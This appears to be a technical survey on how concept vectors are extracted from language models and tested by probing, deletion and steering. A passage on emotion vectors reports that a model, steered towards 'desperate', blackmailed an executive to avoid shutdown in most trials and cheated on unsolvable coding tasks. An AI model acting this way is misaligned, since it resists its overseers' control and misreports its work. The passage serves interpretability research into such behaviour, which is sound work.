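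Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part*, measured this effect with texts on 136 mathematical concepts. With non-mathematical texts (on history, cooking, law and so on) as the reference set, the vectors for different concepts pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine of 0.80 in a model with 7 billion parameters. Using generic mathematical texts instead lowered this only to 0.73. Most of each vector represented something that all the concepts shared. Gangloff therefore centred the vectors by subtracting the average over all the concepts' own texts. The average cosine fell to zero, and the chance that a text about a concept scored higher on that concept's vector than another text did rose from 60 to 75 percent. However, a centred vector depends on the list of concepts, so adding fifty new concepts changes all the old vectors.

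Another way to control the reference set is to match it item by item. In *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Deng, Ju and colleagues (2026) used pairs of images with and without a concept, such as the same scene with and without a cat. They averaged the differences between the paired activations over 100 pairs to get a vector v. Subtracting the two means would give the same vector, but the pairing keeps the background the same on both sides. They then steered the model by replacing an activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength, and counted how often it named the concept. At the best layer, the average success rate was 75 percent for emotions, 59 percent for objects and 25 percent for abstract concepts such as justice and danger. Deng and colleagues conclude that models spread abstract concepts over many layers. The low rate for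 abstract concepts may also reflect the difficulty of finding clean pairs, since justice can't be edited out of a picture the way a cat can.

### Probes and concept activation vectors

A probe uses the same two collections, with the label 1 or 0 on each activation. The usual linear probe, logistic regression, computes

p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

and adjusts the vector w and the number b until the probabilities p(h) fit the labels. The vector w then serves as the concept vector. It is perpendicular to the boundary at which the probe is undecided. Been Kim and colleagues, who worked with image models, named such a vector a concept activation vector in 2018. They also used it to measure how far a classifier relies on a concept, by computing how its score for "zebra", say, changes when an activation moves slightly along the vector for "striped".

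A probe can give a different vector from the difference of means because it also depends on how spread out the activations are. Suppose the activations of English sentences centre on (0, 0) and those of Chinese sentences on (4, 1), and both groups have a standard deviation of 4 along the first axis but 0.1 along the second. The difference of means is (4, 1). The groups overlap heavily along the first axis, so a probe relies almost entirely on the second, and its vector points almost exactly along (0, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.24.

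Probes need enough examples. A flat boundary can separate 200 activations of 4,096 numbers each under practically any labelling, even a random one, so only the accuracy on new examples is informative. Probes also need to be trained on the right property. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on transcripts of the board game Othello. Probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were right 62 to 75 percent of the time, while probes trained to distinguish the current player's pieces from the opponent's reached 99 percent. The model did encode the state of the board, but in terms of the current player and the opponent rather than colour, which a person would probably try first.

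### Recursive feature machines

Both methods above assume that a straight line is enough to tell the two collections apart. Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, which appeared in *Science* in February 2026, dropped this assumption but still obtained a single direction. Their recursive feature machine first fits a nonlinear predictor f, which estimates the label of an activation mainly from the labels of nearby training examples. It then computes the gradient ∇f at each example, the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and combines the gradients into a matrix:

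M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(hᵢ) ∇f(hᵢ)ᵀ

The next round uses M to redefine distance, giving more weight to differences along the directions that matter for the prediction. It then fits f again using this new distance. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction along which the predictions change most overall.

Multiplying each gradient by itself prevents opposite slopes from cancelling. If f(h) = h₁², for example, the gradients point right where h₁ is positive and left where it is negative, so they may average to zero. M still identifies the first axis, whereas a difference of means could miss it. However, an eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so one has to check which direction along it corresponds to more of the concept.

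The method needs little data or computing time. MIT News' *Exposing biases, moods, personalities, and abstract concepts hidden in large language models* describes the training data for "conspiracy theorist" as 100 prompts related to conspiracies and 100 unrelated ones. Finding a vector took fewer than 500 examples and less than a minute on one graphics processor, according to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*. The team tried 512 concepts in five classes (fears, moods, areas of expertise, personas and favourite places) and found that newer and larger models were easier to steer.

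When a model was told to restate a Python program, the vectors in the 2025 paper could make it write the program in JavaScript instead. Of 15 such programs with top marks from an AI judge, 14 ran and passed at least five tests. Recursive feature machines worked best on this task, followed by linear and logistic regression, and difference of means did worse. For translation between human languages, all the methods did about equally well. The vectors were also useful for detection, though recursive feature machines did not always do best there. The team scored detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses. For harmful requests to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, detectors using the best single layer scored 0.85 with a recursive feature machine and 0.73 with logistic regression. For untruthful answers both methods reached 0.91, and for toxic messages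 linear regression was ahead.

The follow-up paper, which shares an author with the original, shows that steering depends heavily on which token the activation is taken from. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026), in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, used 400 prompts about general statements such as "Truth is objective". Half of the prompts began with an instruction, for example to personify someone afraid of marriage, and all of them ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the model's reply. Taking the activation at the third of these tokens, as Beaglehole and colleagues had, made 49.3 percent of the 512 concepts steerable in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Using the first token instead raised the rate for fears from 10 to 75 percent but lowered the rate for moods from 99 to 73 percent.

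Davarmanesh and colleagues then chose, at each layer, the token that attended most to the instruction. This change alone raised the overall rate to 78.2 percent, and the rate reached about 95 percent when they also replaced the labels 1 and 0 with the amount of attention and steered only the layers where that attention was significant. A failure to steer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks a direction for a concept. The high rate is also ambiguous evidence, because the two halves of the prompts differ by an instruction, so the resulting vector may represent playing a person who fears marriage more than it represents the fear.

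### Selecting neurons

Some researchers look for individual neurons instead of directions. In *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025) collected 400 sentences about a concept such as "cat" and 1,000 sentences about other concepts, and treated every neuron as a classifier. They ranked the sentences by the neuron's activation. At each cat sentence in the ranking, they calculated the share of sentences so far that were about cats, and the average of these shares is the neuron's average precision. If a list contains two cat sentences, in places 1 and 3, the average precision is (1 + 2/3) / 2 = 0.83. A neuron counts as an "expert" if its average precision exceeds a cut-off, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.9. A neuron that responded at random would score about 0.29, because 400 of the 1,400 sentences are about cats.

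The result is a set of neurons, which one can write as a vector of ones and zeros. Using more than 300 sentences about the concept hardly changed the set. Using more of the other sentences made the set less consistent, perhaps because some sentences about dogs also mention cats. The method misses concepts that a model spreads so thinly over many neurons that none passes the cut-off. It also cannot separate two concepts that use the same neurons at different strengths, and there is a theoretical reason to expect concepts to share neurons.

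### The linear representation hypothesis and superposition

According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of concept vectors. Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026), in *How to track your tangent space*, give each vector a strength and allow only a few vectors at a time:

h = Σ_{j∈J} aⱼcⱼ, with aⱼ > 0 and cᵢ · cⱼ ≈ 0 for i ≠ j

where the cⱼ are concept vectors of length 1, the aⱼ are their strengths, and J is a small selection from a very large stock of concepts.

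A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and language models probably represent many more concepts than that. Storing more concept vectors than dimensions is called superposition, and it is possible if the vectors may overlap a little. For example, a plane can hold three vectors of length 1 at angles of 120 degrees, so each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first concept is present, with strength 1, projecting the activation on the three vectors gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and replacing negative values with zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two are present, the projections are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies them but understates their strength. If all three are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and cannot be recovered. Superposition thus works only if few concepts are active at once. Higher-dimensional spaces have room for far more vectors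 that overlap only slightly. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons, even if a linear readout has to recover them.

Superposition is compatible with one direction per concept, but the directions overlap. A reading on the "harm" vector therefore includes traces of other active concepts, and adding the vector shifts the readings of every concept that overlaps with it. Superposition also explains why one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, because there are more directions than neurons.

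The hypothesis has a strong form, in which all features a network uses correspond to directions, and a weak form, in which some do. Lee and colleagues report clear counterexamples to the strong form, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for the usual kind of language model. The weak form has plenty of support, but it is hard to refute because its defenders can always reply that it doesn't cover a given counterexample. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a set of inputs. For example, in two models they cite, the relation between countries and capitals was linear but the relation between companies and their chief executives was not, apparently because the training data mentioned company-executive pairs less often.

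According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent. For example, if an embedding space is stretched along one axis, every linearly readable concept remains so, but perpendicular vectors may no longer be perpendicular. Someone who regards the stretched space as equivalent to the original can claim that a concept has a direction, but not that two concepts' directions are perpendicular.

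### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few vectors from a large stock, one can try to recover the whole stock at once. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to do this. From an activation h it computes a long list of strengths a, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from them:

a = ReLU(Wₑh + bₑ)
ĥ = W_d a + b_d

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The columns of W_d are the dictionary, a list of directions that may be many times longer than h. Training minimises

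L = |h − ĥ|² + λ Σ aᵢ

over a large number of activations. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active entries, with λ setting the balance. The directions usually have a fixed length of 1, since the network could otherwise avoid the penalty by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions.

This method needs no labels or list of concepts, but people have to work out afterwards what each entry responds to. Lee and colleagues mention an entry for words beginning with "w" in a small model and one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge entry made Claude write about the bridge.

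The loss favors short descriptions, which are not always the ones people would give. Suppose "red" and "wheel" are perpendicular directions and a picture contains both with strength 1. Two separate entries add λ(1 + 1) = 2λ to the loss. A single "red wheel" entry, pointing halfway between them with strength √2, reconstructs the activation just as well but adds only about 1.41λ. If red things and wheels nearly always occurred together in the training data, the dictionary could end up with an entry for red wheels and none for wheels. A dictionary that reconstructs activations very well may therefore lack a concept that someone needs for a specification, and training with another random seed may produce a different dictionary.

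### Concepts that need more than one direction

Some concepts have a shape that no single direction can capture. Lee and colleagues list circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and spirals for the numbers in addition problems in three other language models. An older kind of network encoded a word's position in a sequence in concentric layers.

When a model arranges concepts in a circle, moving from one to the next takes a rotation, not the addition of a fixed vector. For example, a model might place spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The step from spring to summer is (−1, 1), but adding it to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is far from winter. The step from autumn to winter is the opposite, (1, −1), and all four steps average to zero. A rotation of 90 degrees moves every season to the next. A difference of means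 could still find a direction for "summer", but representing the order of the seasons requires both dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a related case, in which the best probe direction rotates as the quantity it measures changes.

Mackey and colleagues devised a way to separate the straight parts of an activation from the curved ones. If a concept varies only in strength, its vector changes along its own direction, whereas a point on a circle around zero can only move at right angles to its vector. Projecting an activation onto the directions in which it can locally change therefore keeps the straight parts and removes the circular ones. They tested this on a small network that added numbers modulo 53 (as on a clock with 53 hours) and also reproduced a list of other numbers. After the projection, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell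 to chance. Using only the part the projection removed had the opposite effect.

In three language models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, the straight part was usually enough to identify what the model was representing, and often showed it more clearly than the full activation did. Arithmetic was the main exception, and in one model discarding the straight part even made intermediate results easier to identify. The method is approximate, since less regular curves would not separate as cleanly, but the results suggest that a direction is a reasonable first guess for many concepts, though a poor one for those with a cycle or scale.

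*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a sparse autoencoder can represent a curve. A compact group of entries can span the space that contains the whole curve, or many entries can each cover a short stretch of it. Mackey and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 28 entries on their small network, and 22 of those entries covered patches of the curved surface used for addition. Anyone who inspected the 22 entries one at a time would see 22 narrow concepts and could miss the single concept they form together.

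### Reading and writing

A vector reads a concept if projecting activations onto it detects the concept, and writes the concept if adding the vector to activations makes the model express it. A vector can do one without the other. In the example of English and Chinese sentences, the probe vector (0, 1) reads the language almost perfectly. Suppose translating a sentence from English to Chinese shifts it by (4, 1). The translation of an English sentence at (−3, 0) is then at (1, 1). Adding the probe vector instead moves the English sentence to (−3, 1), the position of a different Chinese sentence.

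In a similar example from Beaglehole and colleagues, a direction that distinguishes two languages could also be used to translate between them. They see no prior reason why it should, and regard the connection as a fundamental open question. The evidence is mixed on which method produces vectors that best influence a model's output. Gangloff cites two earlier studies in which differences of means had more influence than probe weights did, contrary to the result for computer programs.

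Researchers can also look for a writing direction without any examples of the concept. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues introduced in 2026, estimates how a small change at one layer affects the model's final state. Gangloff describes its construction for a layer ℓ, starting with a text and two tokens in it, where the second may be the same as the first or come later. The first token's state after layer ℓ is replaced with a variable x, and the remaining layers compute the final state F(x) at the second token. The Jacobian of F is the matrix of partial derivatives ∂Fᵢ/∂xⱼ, and multiplying it by a small change δ in x gives approximately the resulting change in the final state. Averaging these matrices over many ordinary texts and token pairs gives a single matrix J for the layer.

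The model turns its final state into a score for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. Apart from a scaling factor that hardly changes, the score of token t is u_t · h_L, where h_L is the final state and u_t a vector that the model has learned for that token. A small change δ at layer ℓ therefore changes the score by about

u_t · Jδ = (Jᵀu_t) · δ

For a given length of δ, this is largest when δ points along Jᵀu_t, the token's writing vector. For example, if u_t = (1, 0) and J has the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), the writing vector is (1, 2). A step of length 1 along it raises the score by 2.24, while a step of length 1 along u_t raises it by 1. The method maximises the token's score, but the token's probability also depends on how the other tokens' scores change. In Gangloff's tests, adding the writing vector still typically raised the probability of the intended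 token more than that of any other.

Gangloff compared these vectors with centred differences of means in two models. For 48 emotions, the average cosine between the two kinds of vector was 0.06 in one model and 0.09 in the other, which is small but several times what unrelated directions would give. For mathematical concepts, most cosines were close to those of unrelated directions, with medians of 0.02 and 0.01. Adding a vector moves the activation along the writing vector only in proportion to the cosine between them, so a mathematical concept vector would need 50 to 100 times the strength of the writing vector to promote the concept's name equally, and the text becomes incoherent long before that. A good reading vector for "abelian group" may therefore fail to make a model mention abelian groups.

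The lens finds directions for tokens rather than concepts, so the writing vector for "ring" doesn't separate the jewellery from the algebraic structure, and a name of several tokens is represented only by its first token. Mackey and colleagues also show that the lens depends partly on how the model would respond to activations that never occur in practice, so in principle someone could alter the lens's readings without changing the model's ordinary output.

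### Labels, contrasts or neither

Probes and recursive feature machines need labelled examples. The labels can be binary or graded. For example, Beaglehole and colleagues learned a direction for sentiment from product reviews with one to five stars. Difference of means and neuron selection need only two contrasting collections of texts, although sorting texts into collections is a simple form of labelling. Sparse autoencoders and the Jacobian lens need neither labels nor contrasting collections. An autoencoder needs many activations, and the lens needs a word and some ordinary text, such as the BBC news excerpts Gangloff used.

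For a concept such as harm, the extraction method determines how difficult cases are settled. With labels or contrasting texts, the people who assemble the examples decide whether an insult or a lost job counts as harm. With a sparse autoencoder, someone has to decide afterwards which entries, if any, to call "harm". With the Jacobian lens, the vector depends on how the model uses the word "harm", including in phrases such as "no harm done".

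## How can one test whether a vector captures the concept it is named after?

The extraction methods return a vector even when the model lacks the concept, so the vector's name is a hypothesis. One can test it by checking, roughly from the weakest test to the strongest, whether the vector responds to the right examples, whether it ignores cues that merely accompany the concept, whether changing it changes the model's behaviour in the way expected for that concept, and whether all of these results hold across formats and languages.

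A vector can pass one of these tests and fail the next. Suppose an image model's activations have three entries. The first is high when a picture contains a leash, and the second and third are high when it contains a dog. Later layers use only the third entry to write a caption. In a collection of snapshots where nearly every dog is on a leash, the vector (1, 0, 0) picks out the dogs, but it also responds to a leash hanging on a hook. The vector (0, 1, 0) responds to dogs and not to leashes, but adding it to an activation leaves the caption unchanged. Adding (0, 0, 1) puts a dog in the caption. However, if the third entry stays at zero for drawings of dogs, this vector represents "dog in a photograph" at best.

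### Responding to the right examples

Freiesleben has two criteria for whether part of a model represents a concept. The first is coactivation, which means that the part becomes active on instances of the concept. The second is functional role, which one tests by removing or manipulating the part. For example, the variable m in Newton's law of gravity has the functional role of mass because increasing m increases the predicted pull.

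Much of the early evidence for concepts in image networks concerned only coactivation. Network dissection, which David Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares the area of a picture where a channel (a group of neurons that respond to one pattern across the image) is most active with the area that people have outlined as an aeroplane, for example. The score is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. If each covers 60 squares of a grid and they share 20, the score is 20/100 = 0.2. Bau and colleagues set the threshold for a detector at 0.04, and Freiesleben points out that even their best examples reached only about 0.3. In the network that did best, only about a quarter of the concepts matched any channel, while "airplane" matched as many as 37 channels. Räz adds that the method can choose only from a fixed list of concepts, so a channel that responds to something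 missing from the list gets the best name available, which may be wrong.

Such scores need to be compared with what chance would produce. Bau and colleagues mixed the channels by rotating the activation space and found that the matches got worse, which shows that the original matches were not accidental. For cosines, the chance level can be calculated easily, because the cosine of two random directions in d dimensions has a standard deviation of about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) uses a band of two such deviations as the baseline when comparing a concept's vector from texts with its vector from images. For probes, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks in 2019. They gave each word an arbitrary label and trained a second probe to predict it. If the second probe does almost as well as the one trained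 on the real property, the original probe's accuracy mostly reflects its ability to memorise.

A stricter control is to run the same test on an untrained network. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025), Thomas Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. An automated procedure described each dictionary entry and scored how well the description predicted when the entry was active. The scores were similar to those for trained models. A random network has learned nothing, but different words still produce different activations, so an entry can respond reliably to one word or a group of related contexts. A plausible description that predicts when an entry is active is therefore weak evidence that the model learned the concept.

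### Ignoring correlated cues

To test whether a network relies on a concept or on something correlated with it, one has to vary the two separately, which is easiest with artificial pictures. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) generated pictures of simple shapes in 18 classes with invented names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon) and one of two outlines (clean or fuzzy). A dax, for example, is a horizontal row of ovals with clean outlines. They tested three networks pretrained on other pictures and two without pretraining, and based their tests on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's conditions for what counts as a concept.

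Lovering and Pavlick first tested grounding. They drew the same scene in every combination of layout, shape and outline, keeping positions and sizes fixed, and checked whether the networks' label changed exactly when it should. The networks labelled about 98 percent of these pictures correctly. Lovering and Pavlick then gave 99 percent of the training pictures in each class the same colour. On pictures where colour no longer indicated the class, the pretrained networks still got about 75 percent right, compared with 5.6 percent for guessing. Even when colour predicted the class perfectly in training, these networks followed shape about half the time.

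The second test was whether "vertical" has the same representation in a picture of ovals as in one of rectangles. Lovering and Pavlick trained a probe to recognise layouts using three classes that differed only in layout, then applied it to classes with other shapes and outlines. It was more than 99 percent accurate on the classes used in training and roughly 75 percent accurate on the others, where guessing would give 33 percent. Training on 15 classes improved accuracy on new ones. If the only training examples of "vertical" contain clean ovals, the probe cannot separate the features of the layout from those of the ovals, so some of its errors come from the examples and not from the network.

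Testing on new examples from the same source can miss this kind of problem, as Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They wanted a probe that would track a character's emotion throughout a conversation, including when the character hides it or talks about something else, so they generated five types of dialogue and trained a probe to identify which of 15 emotions a character had. On held-out dialogues, its accuracy was 71 to 83 percent for four of the types and 39 percent for the fifth, compared with 7 percent for guessing. But when they applied it to a large collection of ordinary documents, readings were very low overall, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. They concluded that the probe had probably learned peculiarities of the generated dialogues. The held-out dialogues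 had the same peculiarities, so testing on them could not reveal the problem.

### Removing the concept

A vector that passes both kinds of test may still have no effect on what the model does. One way to find out is to delete the concept from the activation. If w is a vector of length 1 that separates the concept from its alternatives, the deletion is

h′ = h − (w · h)w

which sets the reading on w to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to w unchanged. Lovering and Pavlick used a method that finds such directions and can repeat the step. When they deleted layout, probes could no longer tell the layouts apart but could mostly still recognise shape and outline. By this third test, the representations were modular, because one part could go without much damage to the others.

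The fourth test applied the same deletion and checked the labels the networks gave. A network without information about layout should confuse a dax with a class that differs from it only in layout, but should still tell ovals from rectangles. All five networks failed this test because their labels still reflected the layout far more often than chance, even though the probes for layout no longer worked. Repeating the deletion made the labels less accurate, but for shape and outline as well as layout.

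Lovering and Pavlick consider several explanations. The network may store "horizontal" in more than one place, so the probe may read one copy while the labels depend on another. The network may also have a separate representation for a combination such as "horizontal ovals" and base the label on that. Or the deletion may be inadequate, since it removes only what a linear probe can find and they applied it only to the network's final output. They also looked for a causal link across earlier layers. Classes became recognisable only after their components did, and the error rate for classes was about what the errors in the components would predict. But before the last layer, the class errors and component errors mostly occurred on different pictures. They call this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree. The experiment shows that an accurate probe need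 not reveal what a network uses, but it does not show that the network lacks causally effective concepts.

The results of deleting single channels are similarly ambiguous. Freiesleben reports that in a follow-up to network dissection, removing channels reduced accuracy on the affected classes by only about 8 percent on average, though by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes this as evidence against the idea that individual units represent concepts. It is weaker evidence against the idea that directions do, since a network could still represent a concept spread over 37 channels after losing any one of them.

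*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) uses both deletion and its reverse, insertion. For each class, a language model suggests 25 visual concepts, such as "pointy ears" for cats, and CLIP estimates where each appears in the pictures. The method then looks for one direction per concept, so that the directions, weighted by these estimates, together best reconstruct the classifier's activations. The insertion score measures how well the classifier's decision recovers as the most important concepts are restored, and the deletion score measures how much it worsens as they are removed. On 500 classes of photographs, the method scored 0.973 for insertion and 0.902 for deletion. FACE, an earlier method with unnamed directions, scored 0.952 and 0.939.

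Deletion measures whether a direction matters to the decision, so FACE's higher score doesn't show that its directions are named correctly. Swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" would not change any of the scores. But the names did influence which directions the method found. When Akash and colleagues replaced CLIP's estimates with weights learned from the activations alone, the classifier's accuracy stayed the same but the deletion score fell sharply.

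Subtracting a concept's vector can also stop a model from mentioning the concept without removing the information. Deng and colleagues extracted vectors from pairs of images with and without an object, then subtracted the object's vector while the model described a picture of it. The model mentioned the object much less often, especially when they intervened in deeper layers. Yet the internal score for the object's name rose, multiplying its unnormalised probability by a million or more. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model overcompensates because the picture still shows the object. They infer this from the outputs and have not traced the mechanism, but the rise is a reason not to conclude that a model has lost a concept when it stops mentioning it.

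### Adding the concept

Steering tests the opposite direction: whether adding the vector has the effect that the concept would have. Deng and colleagues express this as a ratio. Let s(x) be the model's score for the concept's name, let xᵢ⁺ and xᵢ⁻ be the pictures with and without the concept in the i-th pair, and let s(xᵢ⁻; v) be the score after adding the vector v to the activation of the second picture. The faithfulness ratio is

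ρ = Σᵢ [s(xᵢ⁻; v) − s(xᵢ⁻)] / Σᵢ [s(xᵢ⁺) − s(xᵢ⁻)]

A ratio of 1 means that the vector raises the score as much, in total, as the concept's presence in the pictures does. Across six models, the ratio was between 0.88 and 0.98 for objects and between 0.78 and 0.88 for abstract concepts such as justice. Deng and colleagues take this as strong evidence that the vectors represent the concepts and are not arbitrary directions that happen to disturb the model.

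The ratio is useful because it compares the vector with a real case of the concept, but it depends on the score of a single word. Suppose a cat in the picture raises the score of "cat" by 6 and the score of "whiskers" by 4. A vector that raises the score of "cat" by 5.7 but does not change the score of "whiskers" has a ratio of 0.95, although it reproduces little of the effect of seeing a cat. A direction that only promotes the word "cat" could even reach a ratio of exactly 1 at a suitable strength. The same study reported high ratios, yet its steering made models express abstract concepts only about a quarter of the time.

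Another experiment by Deng and colleagues comes closer to testing a concept's role. They computed a vector from geometry problems with and without auxiliary lines, the extra lines drawn to find a solution. Adding this vector raised the scores of words for relations, such as "parallel", but not of words for actions, such as "connect" or "extend". The models rarely constructed such lines and did not get significantly better at the problems. The vector apparently represents how auxiliary lines look but not what they are for, so a test that checked only words for relations would have overstated how much of the concept it captures.

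AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests both detection and steering for hundreds of concepts in two Gemma 2 models. For steering, a language model scores the output on whether it expresses the concept, follows the user's instruction and reads fluently. The total is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which is zero if any of them is zero, so a vector can't score well by just making the model repeat the concept's name. Asking for the concept in the prompt steered better than any vector, and fine-tuning came second. Difference of means was among the best methods for detection, while sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

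Dana Arad, Aaron Mueller and Yonatan Belinkov followed this up in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features* (2025) by scoring each dictionary entry separately for how well it describes patterns in the input and how clearly it affects the output. Few entries scored high on both. Discarding entries with weak effects on the output made steering two to three times as effective, which brought sparse autoencoders close to methods that use labels. Sparse autoencoders therefore did poorly in AxBench partly because entries were chosen for detecting a concept and then used to produce it. AxBench also shows that good detection is weak evidence of good steering, and that neither is evidence that a vector is the best way to control a model.

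Steering may also fail because of the choice of prompts. In *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, a vector for formality changed little when the model described a bowl of fruit, but it reduced contractions from 49 to 0 across twenty prompts for a message to a friend. Successful steering supports a weaker conclusion than researchers often draw. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) calls a working steering vector a "control handle". To say that the model represents a concept such as honesty, one would have to show that the vector corresponds to a variable the model itself uses in its computation, for example by showing that it works on other kinds of input, affects little else and combines properly with other parts of the computation.

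### The emotion vectors

Sofroniew and colleagues carried out the most thorough validation by steering so far, as the main part of their study of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character feels the emotion. For each emotion, they averaged the activations from the 50th token on, by which point the emotion should be apparent, and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They also removed the main directions in which activations vary on emotionally neutral texts, to reduce the influence of other features.

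The vectors passed the reading tests that the dialogue probe had failed. In ordinary documents, each vector responded most strongly to passages that expressed its emotion. The vectors also responded to situations that imply an emotion without naming it, such as an eviction notice after 18 months of unemployment. To rule out the influence of particular words, Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number in a sentence. As the painkiller dose that the user reported taking rose from safe to dangerous, the "terrified" vector responded more strongly in the later layers.

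They then tested whether the vectors affect the model's choices. They had the model compare 64 activities two at a time and computed a preference score for each, like a chess rating. Readings on "blissful" correlated with the scores at 0.71, and readings on "hostile" at −0.74. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. Across 35 emotions, the effect of adding a vector correlated at 0.85 with the earlier correlation between its readings and the scores. Such a close match would be unexpected if adding vectors merely disrupted the model.

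Some vectors changed the model's behaviour as well as its emotional language. In one scenario, the model works as an assistant at a company and can try to prevent its shutdown by blackmailing an executive about an affair. Adding the "desperate" vector at 5 percent of the usual length of an activation led to blackmail in 72 percent of trials, while subtracting it or adding "calm" reduced the rate to zero. On programming tasks that had no honest solution, the rate of cheating rose from about 5 percent with strong steering against desperation to about 70 percent with strong steering towards it. The model could cheat without showing any desperation in its text. "Happy" and "sad" both reduced blackmail, and strong anger made the model reveal the affair to the whole company, which left it with no leverage. The vectors therefore have more specific effects than making behaviour generally better or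 worse.

This is strong evidence that the vectors share part of the functional role of emotion concepts, but it does not settle which concept each vector captures. The "desperate" vector also promotes the words "urgent" and "bankrupt", and a vector for pressure to act at once might have produced much the same behaviour. The study also does not support the conclusion that the model feels anything, as Sofroniew and colleagues say explicitly. They found that the vectors track the emotion relevant to the current passage, not a lasting state of the assistant.

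Steering may also affect behaviour by changing which words a model is likely to use. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering three smaller models along a direction for arousal (how intense an emotion is) changed how often they refused requests. The proposed mechanism is that the words models use to refuse lie in a region of low arousal and negative feeling, so steering makes those words more or less likely. If so, a model could refuse more or less often without assessing the requests any differently. Word choice would not easily explain the cheating programs, whose text showed no emotion.

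### Across formats and languages

A vector that captures a concept should still work when only the presentation changes. Some vectors do. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) describes vectors for six colours that came from artificial pictures of a single shape on a plain background, with one exact shade for each colour. Adding these vectors to the activations for natural photographs changed the colour in the models' descriptions with at least 84.7 percent accuracy in all three models. The vectors evidently represent something more general than the exact shades in the artificial pictures.

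Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found a case where the vectors with the strongest effect are not the most general ones. They studied seven relations between words, such as antonym, cause–effect and singular–plural, in four language models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Each prompt gave several examples of a relation and a new word to complete. They used 50 prompts per relation in each of three formats: open questions in English, open questions with a foreign language, and multiple choice in English.

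They looked for the relations in the models' attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. To find heads that affect the answer, they took a prompt such as "hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" and replaced the first word of each example with an unrelated one, as in "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?". They then replaced one head's output on the altered prompt with its average output on intact prompts, and measured how much more likely the model became to answer "dirty". The sum of the most effective heads' outputs is called a function vector. Other researchers had introduced function vectors earlier and often treated them as representations of the relation itself.

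To find heads that represent the relation in the same way in every format, Opiełka and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each head's outputs for every pair of prompts. They ranked the heads by how well these similarities predicted whether two prompts shared a relation, regardless of format. They call the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector, but that term usually has a broader meaning, so "invariant vector" is clearer. The top heads in the two rankings barely overlapped. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the rankings shared none of their top 20 heads and six of their top 100.

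Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when they came from different formats, while those from the same type of question had an average cosine of 0.90 even across relations. Invariant vectors grouped mainly by relation. That contrast is partly built in, because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for this property, so the steering experiment is the more independent test. They gave the models prompts with three antonyms followed by two translations into French, and added an antonym vector to see whether the model would complete the next word with its antonym. For "salty", the large Llama model originally gave the first part of the French translation a probability of 49 percent and "sweet" 2 percent. The vectors changed the probabilities as follows:

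| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Invariant vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions in English | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
| Open questions with French | beginnings of French words for "sweet" +31 and +27 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| Multiple choice in English | an opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

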